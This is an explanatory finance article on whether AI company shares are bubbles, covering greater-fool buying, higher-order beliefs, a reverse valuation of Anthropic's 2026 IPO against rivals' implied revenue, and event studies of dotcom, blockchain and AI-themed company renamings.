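# How AI Companies Are Priced on Their Stories: Greater-Fool Buying and Beliefs About Other Investors' Beliefs

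## Price, value and beliefs about other buyers

A share is a part-ownership of a company, and its owner can make money from it in two ways. The company may pay out cash, usually as a dividend, or another investor may buy the share for more than the owner paid. Most buyers count on some of each. Which one a buyer has in mind hardly matters for an electricity company that pays most of its profit to shareholders every year, but it matters a good deal for companies whose shares are expensive because of what investors expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do for them. Much of the cash from AI, if it comes, is years away, but until then the owner of a listed share can sell it on any trading day.

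Economists disagree about how many AI shares are overpriced. Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, thinks most of them are. In the college's interview *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, he describes the profits of most AI companies as "distant and highly uncertain" and attributes their prices to the "Greater Fool Theory", which says that speculators overpay because they expect to sell soon afterwards to a bigger fool. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, examine the industry layer by layer and reach a milder verdict. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter, so its price rests at least partly on real revenue. They find more bubble-like pricing among privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects.

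Smith's explanation combines two claims, that the price is too high and that buyers know this but pay it anyway. Either claim can be true without the other, and the arithmetic of a single share helps show why.

### The price relation

Suppose an investor means to hold a share for one year. At the end of the year the investor will have a dividend and whatever the share then sells for. What that is worth now depends on the discount rate, the yearly return that the investor requires for tying up money at this level of risk. So

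price today = (expected dividend + expected resale price) ÷ (1 + discount rate)

or, in symbols, P₀ = (D₁ + P₁) / (1 + r). Take an invented share that pays $5 a year for ever, and a discount rate of 10%. If investors expect to sell it for $50 in a year's time, they will pay (5 + 50) / 1.1 = $50 today.

This leaves next year's $50 unexplained. But next year's buyer will face the same sum, so P₁ depends in turn on D₂ and P₂, and P₂ on D₃ and P₃. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, repeats the substitution up to some distant year T:

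P₀ = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + … + D_T/(1 + r)^T + P_T/(1 + r)^T

Every term except the last is cash from the company. The last term is the price at the final sale, converted into today's money. If that term shrinks to zero as T moves further into the future, the price equals the discounted value of all the cash the share will ever pay. This discounted value is the share's *fundamental value*, which is what the share is worth to someone who holds it forever. For the invented share, it is 5 / 0.10 = $50.

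However, the one-year relation does not force the last term to shrink. If the same share costs $60, a buyer who expects to sell it for $61 next year is content, because (5 + 61) / 1.1 = 60. The next buyer must expect $62.10, the one after that $63.31, and so on. Each buyer's arithmetic is correct, and each earns exactly 10%.

| Years until the last sale | Price then, if the share costs $50 today | That price in today's money | Price then, if the share costs $60 today | That price in today's money |
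|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $45.45 | $61 | $55.45 |
| 10 | $50 | $19.28 | $75.94 | $29.28 |
| 25 | $50 | $4.61 | $158.35 | $14.61 |
| 50 | $50 | $0.43 | $1,223.91 | $10.43 |

The discounted resale price of the $50 share eventually becomes negligible, while that of the $60 share never falls below $10, the amount by which its price exceeds fundamental value. Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets*, write the general result as price = fundamental value + bubble, where the bubble is what remains of the last resale price after discounting. Their "no-bubble condition" requires that nothing remain. They interpret the bubble as the part of the price that people pay in order to resell.

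Barlevy (2025), in *Why Bubbles Occur*, subtracts the equation for fundamental value from the equation for price and finds that the remainder, the bubble, must also grow each year at the rate of interest, here from $10 to $11 to $12.10. After fifty years it makes up about 96% of the price of the invented share, although the company still pays the same $5. Brunnermeier concludes that if the required return is higher than the economy's growth rate, the bubble would eventually outgrow all the wealth available to buy it. For decades this gave theorists a reason to doubt that sensible, equally informed investors would ever start a bubble.

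"Dividends" should include buybacks here, because many technology companies return cash by buying their own shares. Hirano and Toda work through an extreme case. In round numbers, a company earns $10 million a year, pays no dividend and spends it all on buybacks. At a discount rate of 10%, the company is worth $100 million and stays at that value. Each year the number of shares falls by about 9% and the price of each rises by 10%. An owner who never sells never receives any cash, so the formula gives a single share a fundamental value of zero, which makes its entire price a bubble. Yet there is no bubble in the value of the company as a whole. Hirano and Toda liken the case to Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company, which pays no dividends. AI companies should surely be judged by the company-wide calculation, with buybacks counted as cash paid out, because a shareholder who sells to a company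 spending its own earnings is not relying on a greater fool.

### Expensive shares and bubbles

Few investors work out fundamental value from first principles. They more often quote a *multiple*, the company's market value divided by its yearly sales or profits. A company with a market value of $100 billion and yearly sales of $5 billion trades at 20 times sales. Multiples are useful for comparing companies. Wang and Chen list four reasons for a high price: investors may expect large cash flows, they may apply a low discount rate, the company may own valuable growth options (chances to enter businesses that do not exist yet), or investors may expect other investors to pay more. All four can produce the same multiple, so a high multiple does not establish that a share is overpriced.

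Only the last of these reasons creates a *bubble*, a price that stays above fundamental value because buyers expect to sell to someone else. The invented share at $60 is an example. Writers usually cite the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who in 1990 described a bubble as occurring when "asset prices do not reflect fundamentals". Wang and Chen restate his idea as a price that is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, and that fundamentals do not justify.

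People often use the word "bubble" much more loosely than that. Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Rational Bubbles*, a note written to clear up the confusion, cite researchers who apply it to any large departure of prices from their trend and others who apply it to an explosive rise in prices relative to dividends. Such patterns are easier to observe than fundamental value, but they can have causes other than overpricing. In *Economic theory and asset bubbles* (2007), Barlevy gives the example of fashion accessories. A new line is scarce and its price jumps, then manufacturers make more of the popular items and the price drops. The price chart would look much like that of a stock market boom and crash, even though nobody overpaid in the hope of reselling. Shares in an AI company could rise and fall in the same way if the news about its products first improved and then got worse. Conversely, a share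 can be overpriced for a long time without crashing.

A harder problem is that fundamental value depends on expectations, which differ between investors. Hirano and Toda point out that investors all face the same market price but may value the asset differently. Suppose three investors value a share at $40, $50 and $55. At a price of $52, the most optimistic of them would buy the share and keep it, but at $60 none of them would. In a 2007 article, Barlevy proposes calling an asset unambiguously overvalued only in the second situation, when no trader would pay the going price if they had to hold the asset forever. This test is strict, but it can be applied without knowing whose forecast is right. It does require knowing what the investors believe, and they don't normally publish that.

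Investors who think a share is overpriced but don't own it can bet against it through a *short sale*. Suppose they borrow a share and sell it for $60. If the price falls to $45, they can buy a share, return it to the lender and keep $15 minus the borrowing fee. If the price rises to $90 and they buy then, they lose $30 plus the fee. Brunnermeier's article gives short sales an important role because they let pessimists push a price down. When short selling is difficult or too risky, the price reflects optimists' opinions more strongly.

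*Greater-fool buying* means knowingly paying more than one thinks a share is worth, in the hope of reselling it at a higher price. For example, a buyer who values a share at $50 might pay $60 and plan to sell at $70. The term describes a buyer's reasons, whereas "bubble" describes a price. The two often occur together, but greater-fool buying can happen without a bubble. In the example of the three investors, the one who values the share at $40 might buy it at $52 to sell to the one who values it at $55, which is greater-fool buying even though the price is not above every investor's valuation.

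### What investors think other investors think

The greater-fool buyer holds two kinds of belief. "This company is worth $50 a share" is a *first-order belief*, a belief about the company or the market itself. "Other investors think it is worth $70" is a *higher-order belief*, a belief about other people's beliefs, and so is "other investors think that most people will pay $80 next year". Higher-order beliefs are part of the price relation from the start, because next year's price is what next year's buyer will pay, and that depends on what that buyer then expects the following buyer to pay.

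Higher-order beliefs can differ from first-order ones even when everyone agrees about the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Every student knows this, but each may think that nobody else does. When one student mentions it aloud, no one learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

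The same can hold for an overpriced share. Brunnermeier describes a market in which every investor knows that the price exceeds anything the asset could pay out, but not every investor knows that the others know it. Each can hope to sell to somebody who has not noticed. If the company's finance director announced on a public call that the shares were worth $50, not $60, and everybody believed it, that hope would be gone. As with the late instructor, the listeners would have learned only that the others also know.

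Common knowledge does not always destroy a price above fundamental value. Everyone knows that a banknote pays no dividend, but everyone accepts it because others will. Barlevy's 2025 article distinguishes money from greater-fool buying by who gains. Money can keep its value among people who all know the same things because trading it helps all of them, for instance by letting the young save for old age. A buyer who hopes to profit at the next buyer's expense needs that buyer to believe something different.

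### Three buyers at the same price

Suppose three people buy the $60 share on the same morning. The first, a believer, has read about the company's AI products, expects them to bring in a lot of cash, and values the share at $80. The believer would buy it even if the stock exchange were about to close for good. The forecast may be bad, and if enough people share it the price may be far too high, but the believer is paying less than they think the share is worth.

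The second has noticed that the share doubled last year and expects more of the same. Economists call such a person an extrapolator. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018) use "extrapolation" to mean forming expectations about future returns from past returns. An extrapolator may have no view about the cash the company will pay. Barlevy (2025) summarises how a boom goes in their model. Good dividends lead extrapolators to expect high returns, their buying raises the price, and the rise confirms what they expected. They need not think the price is too high at any point during the rise. If dividends then disappoint, extrapolators eventually lack the income to go on buying, the price stalls, and the enthusiastic buyers begin to sell.

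Only the third buyer, who thinks the share is worth $50 but expects to sell it for $70, is a greater-fool buyer. Barlevy stresses that such buyers need not be caught up in a mania. They can soberly judge both the company and how others will behave, though they may be wrong about the others.

Smith's interview covers speculators looking for a bigger fool, "story stocks" whose buyers are drawn to fanciful claims about AI, and the fear of missing out that comes from watching a neighbour get rich. These are different states of mind, but people often don't distinguish them in ordinary talk, and they can be hard to tell apart even in a famous case. Isaac Newton made £7,000 on shares of the South Sea Company in 1720, bought again later that year and lost £20,000. Smith and Brunnermeier interpret these same trades differently. Smith presents Newton as blinded by the fear of missing out, while Brunnermeier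 lists him among the investors who tried to *ride the bubble*, that is, to stay in a market they thought overpriced and leave before it fell.

Each kind of buyer therefore calls for different evidence. The test for believers is whether the cash they expect is plausible and, later, whether it arrived. Extrapolators should show up in data on expectations and purchases, if both rise after prices have risen and without fresh news about profits. Greater-fool buying is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence that the same person, at the time of purchase, valued the shares below their price and expected to sell them above it. Share prices don't show either belief, and trading records seldom do.

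Other records sometimes help identify greater-fool buying. Brunnermeier cites work by Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth on Hoare's Bank, which made money on South Sea shares while giving many indications that it considered them overvalued. That is close to the evidence needed. Brunnermeier also cites the heavy holdings of technology shares that hedge funds built up between 1998 and 2000. Those holdings alone are weaker evidence, since a fund that sincerely believed in the internet would have bought the same shares.

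## How an AI story is turned into a share price

A believer, who buys a share for the cash the company will pay, can put that belief into numbers. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, describes how in *Narrative and Numbers* (2017). The investor tells a story about the company, then turns each part of it into an input: how big the market will be, how much of it the company will win, what profit it will make on each sale, how much it must invest and how risky all this is. The investor then calculates a value from these inputs and can compare it with the market price. In a *reverse valuation*, the investor starts from the market price and works out how much growth and profit would be needed to justify it.

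Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, suits both exercises. It published its accounts in October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

### From the story to a value

Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, valued the company from its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), lists his main inputs. They fit together like this:

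1. Revenue is the size of the market times the company's share of it. Damodaran expects a very large market for AI products and thinks Anthropic's revenue could plausibly approach $1 trillion in 2036.
2. He expects an operating margin of 27.5%, so $1 trillion of revenue would bring $275 billion of profit before interest and tax. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, about $217 billion would remain.
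3. Growth costs money. Damodaran assumes that each dollar invested brings in three dollars of extra yearly sales. Anthropic's sales now run at about $68 billion a year, so reaching $1 trillion would take roughly $310 billion of investment.
4. He discounts future cash at 9.74% a year, which makes a dollar received in 2036 worth 39 cents today.

The result is a value of $1.48 trillion.

A much shorter calculation gives a similar value. If revenue grows by 4% a year after 2036, the company would have about $212 billion left after tax and investment in 2037. Cash that grows at a steady rate forever is worth next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate). (The invented $5 share had zero growth, so its value was 5 / 0.10.) Here the formula gives 212 / (0.0974 − 0.04), or $3.7 trillion in 2036, which is worth $1.46 trillion today. The shortcut ignores the cash that Anthropic earns or spends before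 2036, so the close match is partly luck, but it is good enough to show how much each input matters.

| Input changed, with the others as above | Approximate value today |
|---|---|
| None | $1.46 trillion |
| 2036 revenue of $1.5 trillion (Damodaran's best case) | $2.19 trillion |
| 2036 revenue of $200 billion (his worst case) | $0.29 trillion |
| Operating margin of 20% | $1.03 trillion |
| Discount rate of 12% | $0.85 trillion |

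Revenue moves the value most. It is also the input that owes most to the story.

### What the accounts can settle

In its prospectus, Anthropic values knowledge workers' work in 2025 at more than $40 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that this is those workers' total wages, and that a standard prospectus would narrow the figure to the part the company could hope to win. Damodaran assumes a 2.5% share of the $40 trillion in his central case and 0.5% in his worst case, and no one can tell from the accounts which is right.

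Anthropic's sales have grown very quickly, but the record is short. Revenue rose from $197 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and about $16.9 billion in the third. The third quarter added $5.4 billion, less than the $6.8 billion added in the second. Projecting one year ahead from these figures, Cape Fear Advisors gets about $82 billion if the slowdown continues and $193 billion or more if growth returns to any of the rates it measured in the filing. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, so the products that earned most of the money had little sales history.

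Profit is no easier to project. Damodaran notes that the cost of computing fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, the kind of trend needed to reach a 27.5% margin in 2036. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but much of this was an accounting charge on bonds that holders can exchange for shares. Even without that charge, Damodaran finds an operating loss of more than $8 billion for the first half of the year, about half of sales. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter, but one profitable quarter is weak evidence that it will reach the projected margin.

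Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, about half of it due by the end of 2030, according to the November prospectus figures in Phalippou's *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026). That half averages over $100 billion a year, well above current sales. Anthropic has therefore committed to the spending of a much larger company without commitments of that size from its customers. The commitments are ordinary running costs if the revenue comes, but if it doesn't, they could make the worst case worse than a low revenue figure suggests.

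With so much uncertain, honest estimates can differ widely. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports that New Constructs, a research firm, thinks Anthropic may be worth $144 billion, about a tenth of Damodaran's figure. Damodaran compares reading the prospectus to looking at a kindergarten pupil's report card, possibly a gifted pupil's, to decide how much to save for university. Phalippou would rather not calculate a value at all, since "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics", and he asks what evidence could attach meaningful probabilities to any of these outcomes. This is a strong objection to announcing a single value, but a weaker one to a reverse valuation, which makes no forecast of its own and only works out the forecast implied by the price.

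### Anthropic's price after its first day

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in the largest initial public offering on record, and they closed that day at $97.17. Outlets then reported different valuations for the company. Bhuiyan (2026) gave $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, and Cameron (2026) gave $1.27 trillion in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gave higher figures of $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.75 trillion at the close.

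The two closing values differ because they use different share counts. Dividing each by $97.17 gives 13.1 billion shares for Cameron's figure and 18 billion for the higher one. The larger count is "fully diluted", the term Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) uses for the $1.5 trillion, which means it includes shares that do not exist yet but that people have a right to receive. By Cameron's account, employees alone hold about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other share awards. Exchangeable bonds may explain part of the rest. The headline figures of $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion therefore differ in both share price and share count, since the first multiplies the closing price by existing shares and the second multiplies the offer price by all potential shares. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found the same split a week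 earlier, when a single price range produced headlines from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion.

For a buyer, the larger count is the better guide, because employees will surely exercise nearly all their options, which let them buy shares at $2.91 on average. They would pay the company about $5 billion for shares worth $175 billion at the closing price, and those shares would have the same claim on future cash as any others. The special shares that give the founders and a trust their control do not belong in either count because they carry no economic rights, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains.

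Both totals also apply a price set by the buyers of a small fraction of the shares to the whole company. Anthropic (2026) put the number of shares sold in the public offering at 1.127 billion, about 6% of the diluted count.

Take the lower value first, $1.3 trillion, or about 19 times annualised sales. Suppose buyers want 10% a year for ten years, the company pays no dividends, and in 2036 investors will pay 25 times its yearly profits. Then

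- value needed in 2036: $1.3 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ = $3.37 trillion
- profit needed: $3.37 trillion ÷ 25 = $135 billion
- revenue needed at a 30% profit margin after tax: $135 billion ÷ 0.30 = $450 billion
- growth needed from $68 billion: (450 ÷ 68)^(1/10) − 1 = 21% a year

The next table varies the margin and the market value.

| Profit margin after tax | Revenue needed at $1.3 trillion | Yearly growth | Revenue needed at $1.75 trillion | Yearly growth |
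|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $674 billion | 26% | $908 billion | 30% |
| 30% | $450 billion | 21% | $605 billion | 24% |
| 40% | $337 billion | 17% | $454 billion | 21% |

Alphabet, Google's parent, came close to doing this. Its annual reports show that revenue grew 18% a year, from $66 billion in 2014, nearly Anthropic's present rate, to $350 billion in 2024, when it kept 29% as profit. If Anthropic repeated that decade exactly and then sold for 25 times profits, a buyer at the $1.3 trillion valuation would earn about 7% a year. At $1.75 trillion, the return would be about 4%, less than the 5% or so that Cape Fear Advisors give for US government bonds. So for a buyer at the closing price to match those bonds, Anthropic would have to do better than one of the most successful companies in history did from about the same size. It could, as its sales have so far grown much faster than Alphabet's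 did in 2014.

The assumed price of 25 times profits deserves suspicion because it is a forecast of what other investors will think in 2036. In this calculation, the buyer receives nothing until then, so the whole return comes from the resale price. With a 10% discount rate, 25 times profits is fair only if the cash paid to shareholders then grows by almost 6% a year forever, even if the company pays out all its profit. Damodaran's calculation is more cautious about the resale price. In the shortened version, the company sells for about 17 times its after-tax operating profit in 2036, so he needs revenue near $1 trillion, and growth of about 31% a year, to reach a value that is still below the closing price.

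Issuing new shares further increases the profit a company needs. If Anthropic paid its staff partly in stock and the number of shares rose by 2% a year, it would need 22% more profit in 2036 for each shareholder to earn the same return.

The choice of horizon matters just as much. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, gave Anthropic only until 2031 to grow into a price of $2 trillion, the top of the range investors were then discussing. They assumed a 10% return, a final multiple of 21.3 and an after-tax margin of 23.7%, and reported that the company would need $519 billion of revenue. Those assumptions give about $640 billion; the published figure is closer to the result for a 30% margin. Either way, revenue would have to grow by at least 50% a year. Much of the difference from the earlier growth rate of 21% comes from the deadline. With the earlier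 assumptions and a price of $1.3 trillion, a five-year limit raises the required growth to 33%. Bernstein and Cummings call their assumptions conservative, but an ordinary multiple in 2031 implies that Anthropic's exceptional growth will be over by then, which a believer would dispute.

Cape Fear Advisors value Anthropic without forecasting, by applying the multiples of Alphabet and Meta, the owner of Facebook, to Anthropic's current sales. Alphabet and Meta traded at 8.4 and 6.7 times sales in late October. The rest of Anthropic's price is payment for future growth. That proportion is 62–69% at a price of $1.5 trillion and 68–74% at $1.75 trillion. It was a little under two-thirds when Facebook began trading in 2012 and Tesla in 2010, and at most a fifth for Google in 2004, so a high proportion has not ruled out success. But Facebook's buyers had paid about $50 billion for future growth,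 while Anthropic's have paid more than $1 trillion.

### Comparable companies and Palantir

Bankers usually price a new share by starting from the multiples of similar listed companies, rather than from a forecast of cash in 2036. In August 2026, a report carried by the exchange operator Euronext named some possible comparisons for Anthropic. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, traded at 53 times the revenue expected for 2026, while the rocket and AI company SpaceX and the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare both traded at 41.6 times. Anthropic, at 26 times annualised sales, looks almost cheap beside them. But if investors have overpriced those companies, a price for Anthropic based on theirs will be too high as well.

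A reverse valuation of Palantir needs only its price-to-sales multiple. For investors to earn 10% a year for ten years, the company's value would have to rise from 53 times today's sales to 137 times. If it then traded at 25 times profits, yearly profit would have to be 5.5 times today's revenue. With a 30% margin, revenue would have to grow about 18-fold, or 34% a year for a decade. Software can be very profitable, but even a 50% margin would require 27% a year. If investors in 2036 were willing to pay 50 times profits, the 30% margin would require 25% a year, but those investors would then face the same problem of justifying a high price. By this measure, Palantir's price required considerably faster growth than Anthropic's, although Palantir starts from much lower sales, and a small company has more room to multiply its sales.

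### How uncertainty can raise a price

The discussion so far treats growth as a single number. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) that treating growth this way makes young companies look more overpriced than they are. Investors who are unsure how fast a company will grow should pay more for it than investors who expect the same average growth but are certain of it.

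Uncertainty about growth can raise a share's value even when the average expected growth rate stays the same. With a discount rate of 10%, a share whose dividend is certain to grow by 4% a year forever is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.04), or 16.7 times next year's dividend. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 8%, the average is still 4%, but the share is worth 10 times the dividend in the first case and 50 times in the second, for an average of 30. Because growth compounds, the higher rate adds more to the share's value than the lower rate takes away.

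A buyer who meant to hold the share forever would pay 30, so the price doesn't depend on a greater fool. It still falls from 30 to 10 if growth turns out to be zero, even though the buyers judged the odds correctly.

The example is exaggerated, because no company can grow by 8% a year forever in an economy that grows by 4%. If its dividends started at a thousandth of national output, they would exceed all of it within two centuries. Those distant years matter to the valuation, since 40% of the value in the good case comes from dividends more than fifty years away. Pástor and Veronesi address this by assuming that competition ends a company's unusual profits at some date. After that date, its market value in their model is no higher than the book value of its assets.

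A rough version of such a limit lets growth differ for fifteen years and then sets it at 4% in every case.

| Growth of the dividend | Value as a multiple of next year's dividend |
|---|---|
| 4% for certain | 16.7 |
| 0% or 8% for ever | 30.0 |
| 0% or 8% for fifteen years, then 4% | 18.0 |
| −12% or 20% for fifteen years, then 4% | 42.6 |

With the limit in place, modest uncertainty adds only 8% to the value, but very wide uncertainty still more than doubles it. The argument is therefore weak for an electricity company and potentially strong for an AI developer. Damodaran's extreme cases for Anthropic correspond to revenue growth of about 11% and 36% a year. If the two cases are equally likely, expected revenue in 2036 is $850 billion, whereas steady growth at the average of the two rates would produce only about $576 billion.

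Pástor and Veronesi calculated how uncertain investors would have had to be to justify the March 2000 prices on the Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology companies trade. They concluded that the necessary uncertainty was high but plausible. Anyone can defend any price by assuming enough uncertainty. Pástor and Veronesi partly answer this objection by arguing that great uncertainty should also make prices swing violently as news arrives, as Nasdaq prices did. The swings support their explanation, but investors copying one another would also cause them.

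Their later paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), explains why the shares of a whole new industry might rise and then fall together. While few companies use a technology, its failure would hurt few people, so investors ask for little extra return to bear the risk. If it proves good enough for the whole economy to adopt, everyone's income comes to depend on it. Investors then demand a higher return, which pushes prices down even as the technology succeeds. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns that fit this account in American railways before 1861 and in internet shares around 2000. They call the rise and fall a "bubble" in the looser sense of a price pattern that investors could not have predicted.

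This is probably the best defence of high AI prices. It justifies paying for a small chance of enormous success, but not pricing every competitor as if its chance were large.

### When investors price every rival to win

Bradford Cornell and Damodaran named that mistake in *The Big Market Delusion* (2020). A huge new market attracts many companies, and each company's founders and backers are confident that it will do well. Each price can look reasonable on its own, but together the prices require more revenue than the market can supply.

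Suppose four companies compete for a market that will be worth $2 trillion a year, and one of them will take it all. If investors give each company a 25% chance, each has expected annual revenue of $500 billion, and the total matches the $2 trillion market. If each company's shareholders put its chance at 50%, the total is $4 trillion. Uncertainty about the winner cannot justify those prices, because the four chances add up to 200% and only one company can win. An analyst can check for this error by running a reverse valuation for every rival and comparing the total implied revenue with the size of the market.

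To justify a valuation of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would need revenue of $605 billion in 2036, assuming the 10% return, 30% margin and final multiple of 25 used earlier. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has no stock-market price yet. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that private trades valued it at $908 billion in July 2026, which would require revenue of about $314 billion on the same assumptions. Together the two companies would need roughly $920 billion a year, compared with the $690 billion or so that Google and Meta now take in between them, by Bernstein and Cummings's figures.

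SpaceX also develops AI models. Justifying its $1.95 trillion market value would require another $674 billion in revenue, but some of that would come from rockets and satellites, and nobody outside the company can say how much. Google, Microsoft, Meta and several Chinese companies also expect AI revenue, but it is hard to separate from the rest of their much larger businesses. The total has to exclude suppliers such as Nvidia. Anthropic pays for chips and computing with money from its customers, so counting both its revenue and its suppliers' would count the same dollars twice.

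The $920 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI would need is only 2.3% of the $40 trillion wage bill, but customers will keep some of what AI saves them. If AI saved a tenth of all knowledge workers' wages, or $4 trillion, and customers paid a quarter of that to the companies selling it, those companies would receive $1 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI would need nearly all of it. They could comfortably reach $920 billion only if AI replaces much more work than that or creates large new markets, as many believers expect. Damodaran helped to name the big market delusion, but he evidently expects a very big market here, since he still projects revenue near $1 trillion for Anthropic. If that were 40% of the market, the whole market would be $2.5 trillion.

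The test may also be too lenient, because it assumes that the rivals keep a 30% margin while they compete for customers, which Phalippou doubts. In March 2026 the four leading developers were within 22 points of each other on Arena, a ranking based on which model's answers users prefer. On that scale, users would choose the top model over the fourth only about 53% of the time. Customers who barely notice the difference can bargain over price. Anthropic replies that companies build Claude so deeply into their work that switching becomes hard, which Damodaran considers possible but not fully tested. If competition cut the margin to 20%, Anthropic and OpenAI would need about $1.4 trillion of revenue.

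Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor whom Cameron interviewed, says that Anthropic must now grow into a valuation "that assumes it wins at absolutely everything". On the figures here, that is too strong a claim about the first-day price, which Anthropic could also justify by sharing a very large market with others. The claim is closer to the truth if OpenAI's price is also right and the market is large rather than very large. In that case, shareholders in both companies may sincerely believe forecasts that are each possible on their own, but some will have paid for customers that only one of the two companies can have.

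## What an AI name or label does to a share price

A reverse valuation cannot separate what investors pay for the business from what they pay for the "AI" label. Name changes come closest to testing the label alone, because a company can rename itself in a day, long before its business has time to change.

### Measuring the effect of a name

Economists measure such effects with an *event study*. They begin with the return a share would normally have earned on a given day in view of what the whole market did:

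expected return = a + b × market return

Researchers estimate a and b from how the share moved in an earlier period. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.5. If the market rises by 1% on the day of an announcement and the share rises by 12%, the expected return is 1.5% and the abnormal return is 12 − 1.5 = 10.5%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over a period around the announcement, so it includes the effect of trading by people who heard early and by people who reacted late.

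A single company is weak evidence, because the shares of very small companies often move sharply for no visible reason. A share that typically moves by 8% a day will typically move by about 25% over ten days without any news. Across 95 companies whose shares move independently, these random moves mostly cancel out, and the average return over the ten days would typically be within 3% of zero.

### Dotcom names, added and dropped

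The best-known study of this kind is *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), in which Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau examined 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Rau's web page on this research, *Name Changes*, gives a cumulative abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around each name-change announcement. The gain was similar regardless of how involved the company was with the internet.

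Internet shares were rising fast at the time, and adjusting for the whole market does not remove a rise in one industry. But even an industry whose shares double in a year gains only about 3% in ten trading days, so this cannot explain much of the 74%. A more serious limit is that almost all 95 stocks traded "over the counter", through dealers and away from the main exchanges, as Owen Lamont notes in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, an April 2026 article for the investment firm Acadian. A little buying can move prices a long way in that market, and few large investors take part.

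Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau saw no sign that the gain faded after the announcement, and they called it permanent. This is good evidence that investors did not quickly change their minds, but it does little to show that the new prices were right, because internet shares in general kept rising until March 2000.

*Managerial actions in response to a market downturn* (Cooper, Khorana and colleagues, 2005) found that after the crash, few companies were still adding dotcom names and many were dropping them. The companies that dropped them earned abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. Sixty days is a long window for volatile shares, and dropping the name may sometimes have meant dropping a business that lost money, which would be good news in itself. Still, a change in what investors like explains why shares jumped both when companies added ".com" and when they removed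 it, and it is hard to think of a fixed piece of information about a company that would do the same.

Rau's third study of names, with Cooper and Huseyin Gulen, covered mutual funds, which pool savers' money to buy shares. Funds that changed their names to match an investment style that was doing well, or to drop one that was doing badly, attracted about 30% more money over the following year than expected, though their performance did not improve. This result helps explain why people buy a label, which share prices alone do not show. An investor in an ordinary mutual fund buys and sells at the value of the fund's holdings, however popular the fund is, and so cannot profit by selling to a greater fool. So at least some people respond to a name because they believe it reflects something about what they are buying.

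### Blockchain names

The next wave came with the cryptocurrency boom of 2017. In December of that year, Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a small drinks maker, renamed itself Long Blockchain Corp., after the shared record-keeping technology behind bitcoin. Its shares nearly tripled, according to Reuters' *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026). Other accounts put the rise at almost 300% or even 500%, probably because they measured at different moments. Bioptix, which made diagnostic equipment, had become Riot Blockchain that October, and its shares rose more than fivefold in three months. Nasdaq delisted Long Blockchain within months, while Riot is still in the cryptocurrency business as Riot Platforms.

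Studies of larger groups suggest that most of the gain was short-lived. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* (2026), a software-compiled survey of published sources, includes a study of 82 companies in 13 countries whose shares were 32% higher the day after the change. Thirty days later the premium was 3.5%. In another sample of 40 companies, the gains had mostly disappeared by about the 29th day. A study of ten companies found abnormal returns that lasted two months, but ten is a small sample for shares this volatile.

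When an AI label loses nearly all its effect on a share price within a month, the gain looks like the result of a brief burst of attention. Gains from dotcom names lasted longer, perhaps because investors stayed enthusiastic about internet shares as a whole for longer.

### The AI renamings

Lamont found 33 companies on major US exchanges that took AI-themed names between 2023 and April 2026. Four did so in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in early 2026. Many were replacing names that followed an earlier fashion. The NFT Gaming Co, named after digital collectables, became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI.

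For most of this period the new names seem to have had little effect on share prices. Lamont lists eleven of the companies and knows of no "eye-popping" rise in any of them. One of them, the karaoke-equipment maker The Singing Machine Company, bought an AI logistics business in September 2024 and became Algorhythm Holdings. Reuters reports that its shares fell more than 37% that month, after rising 42% in August.

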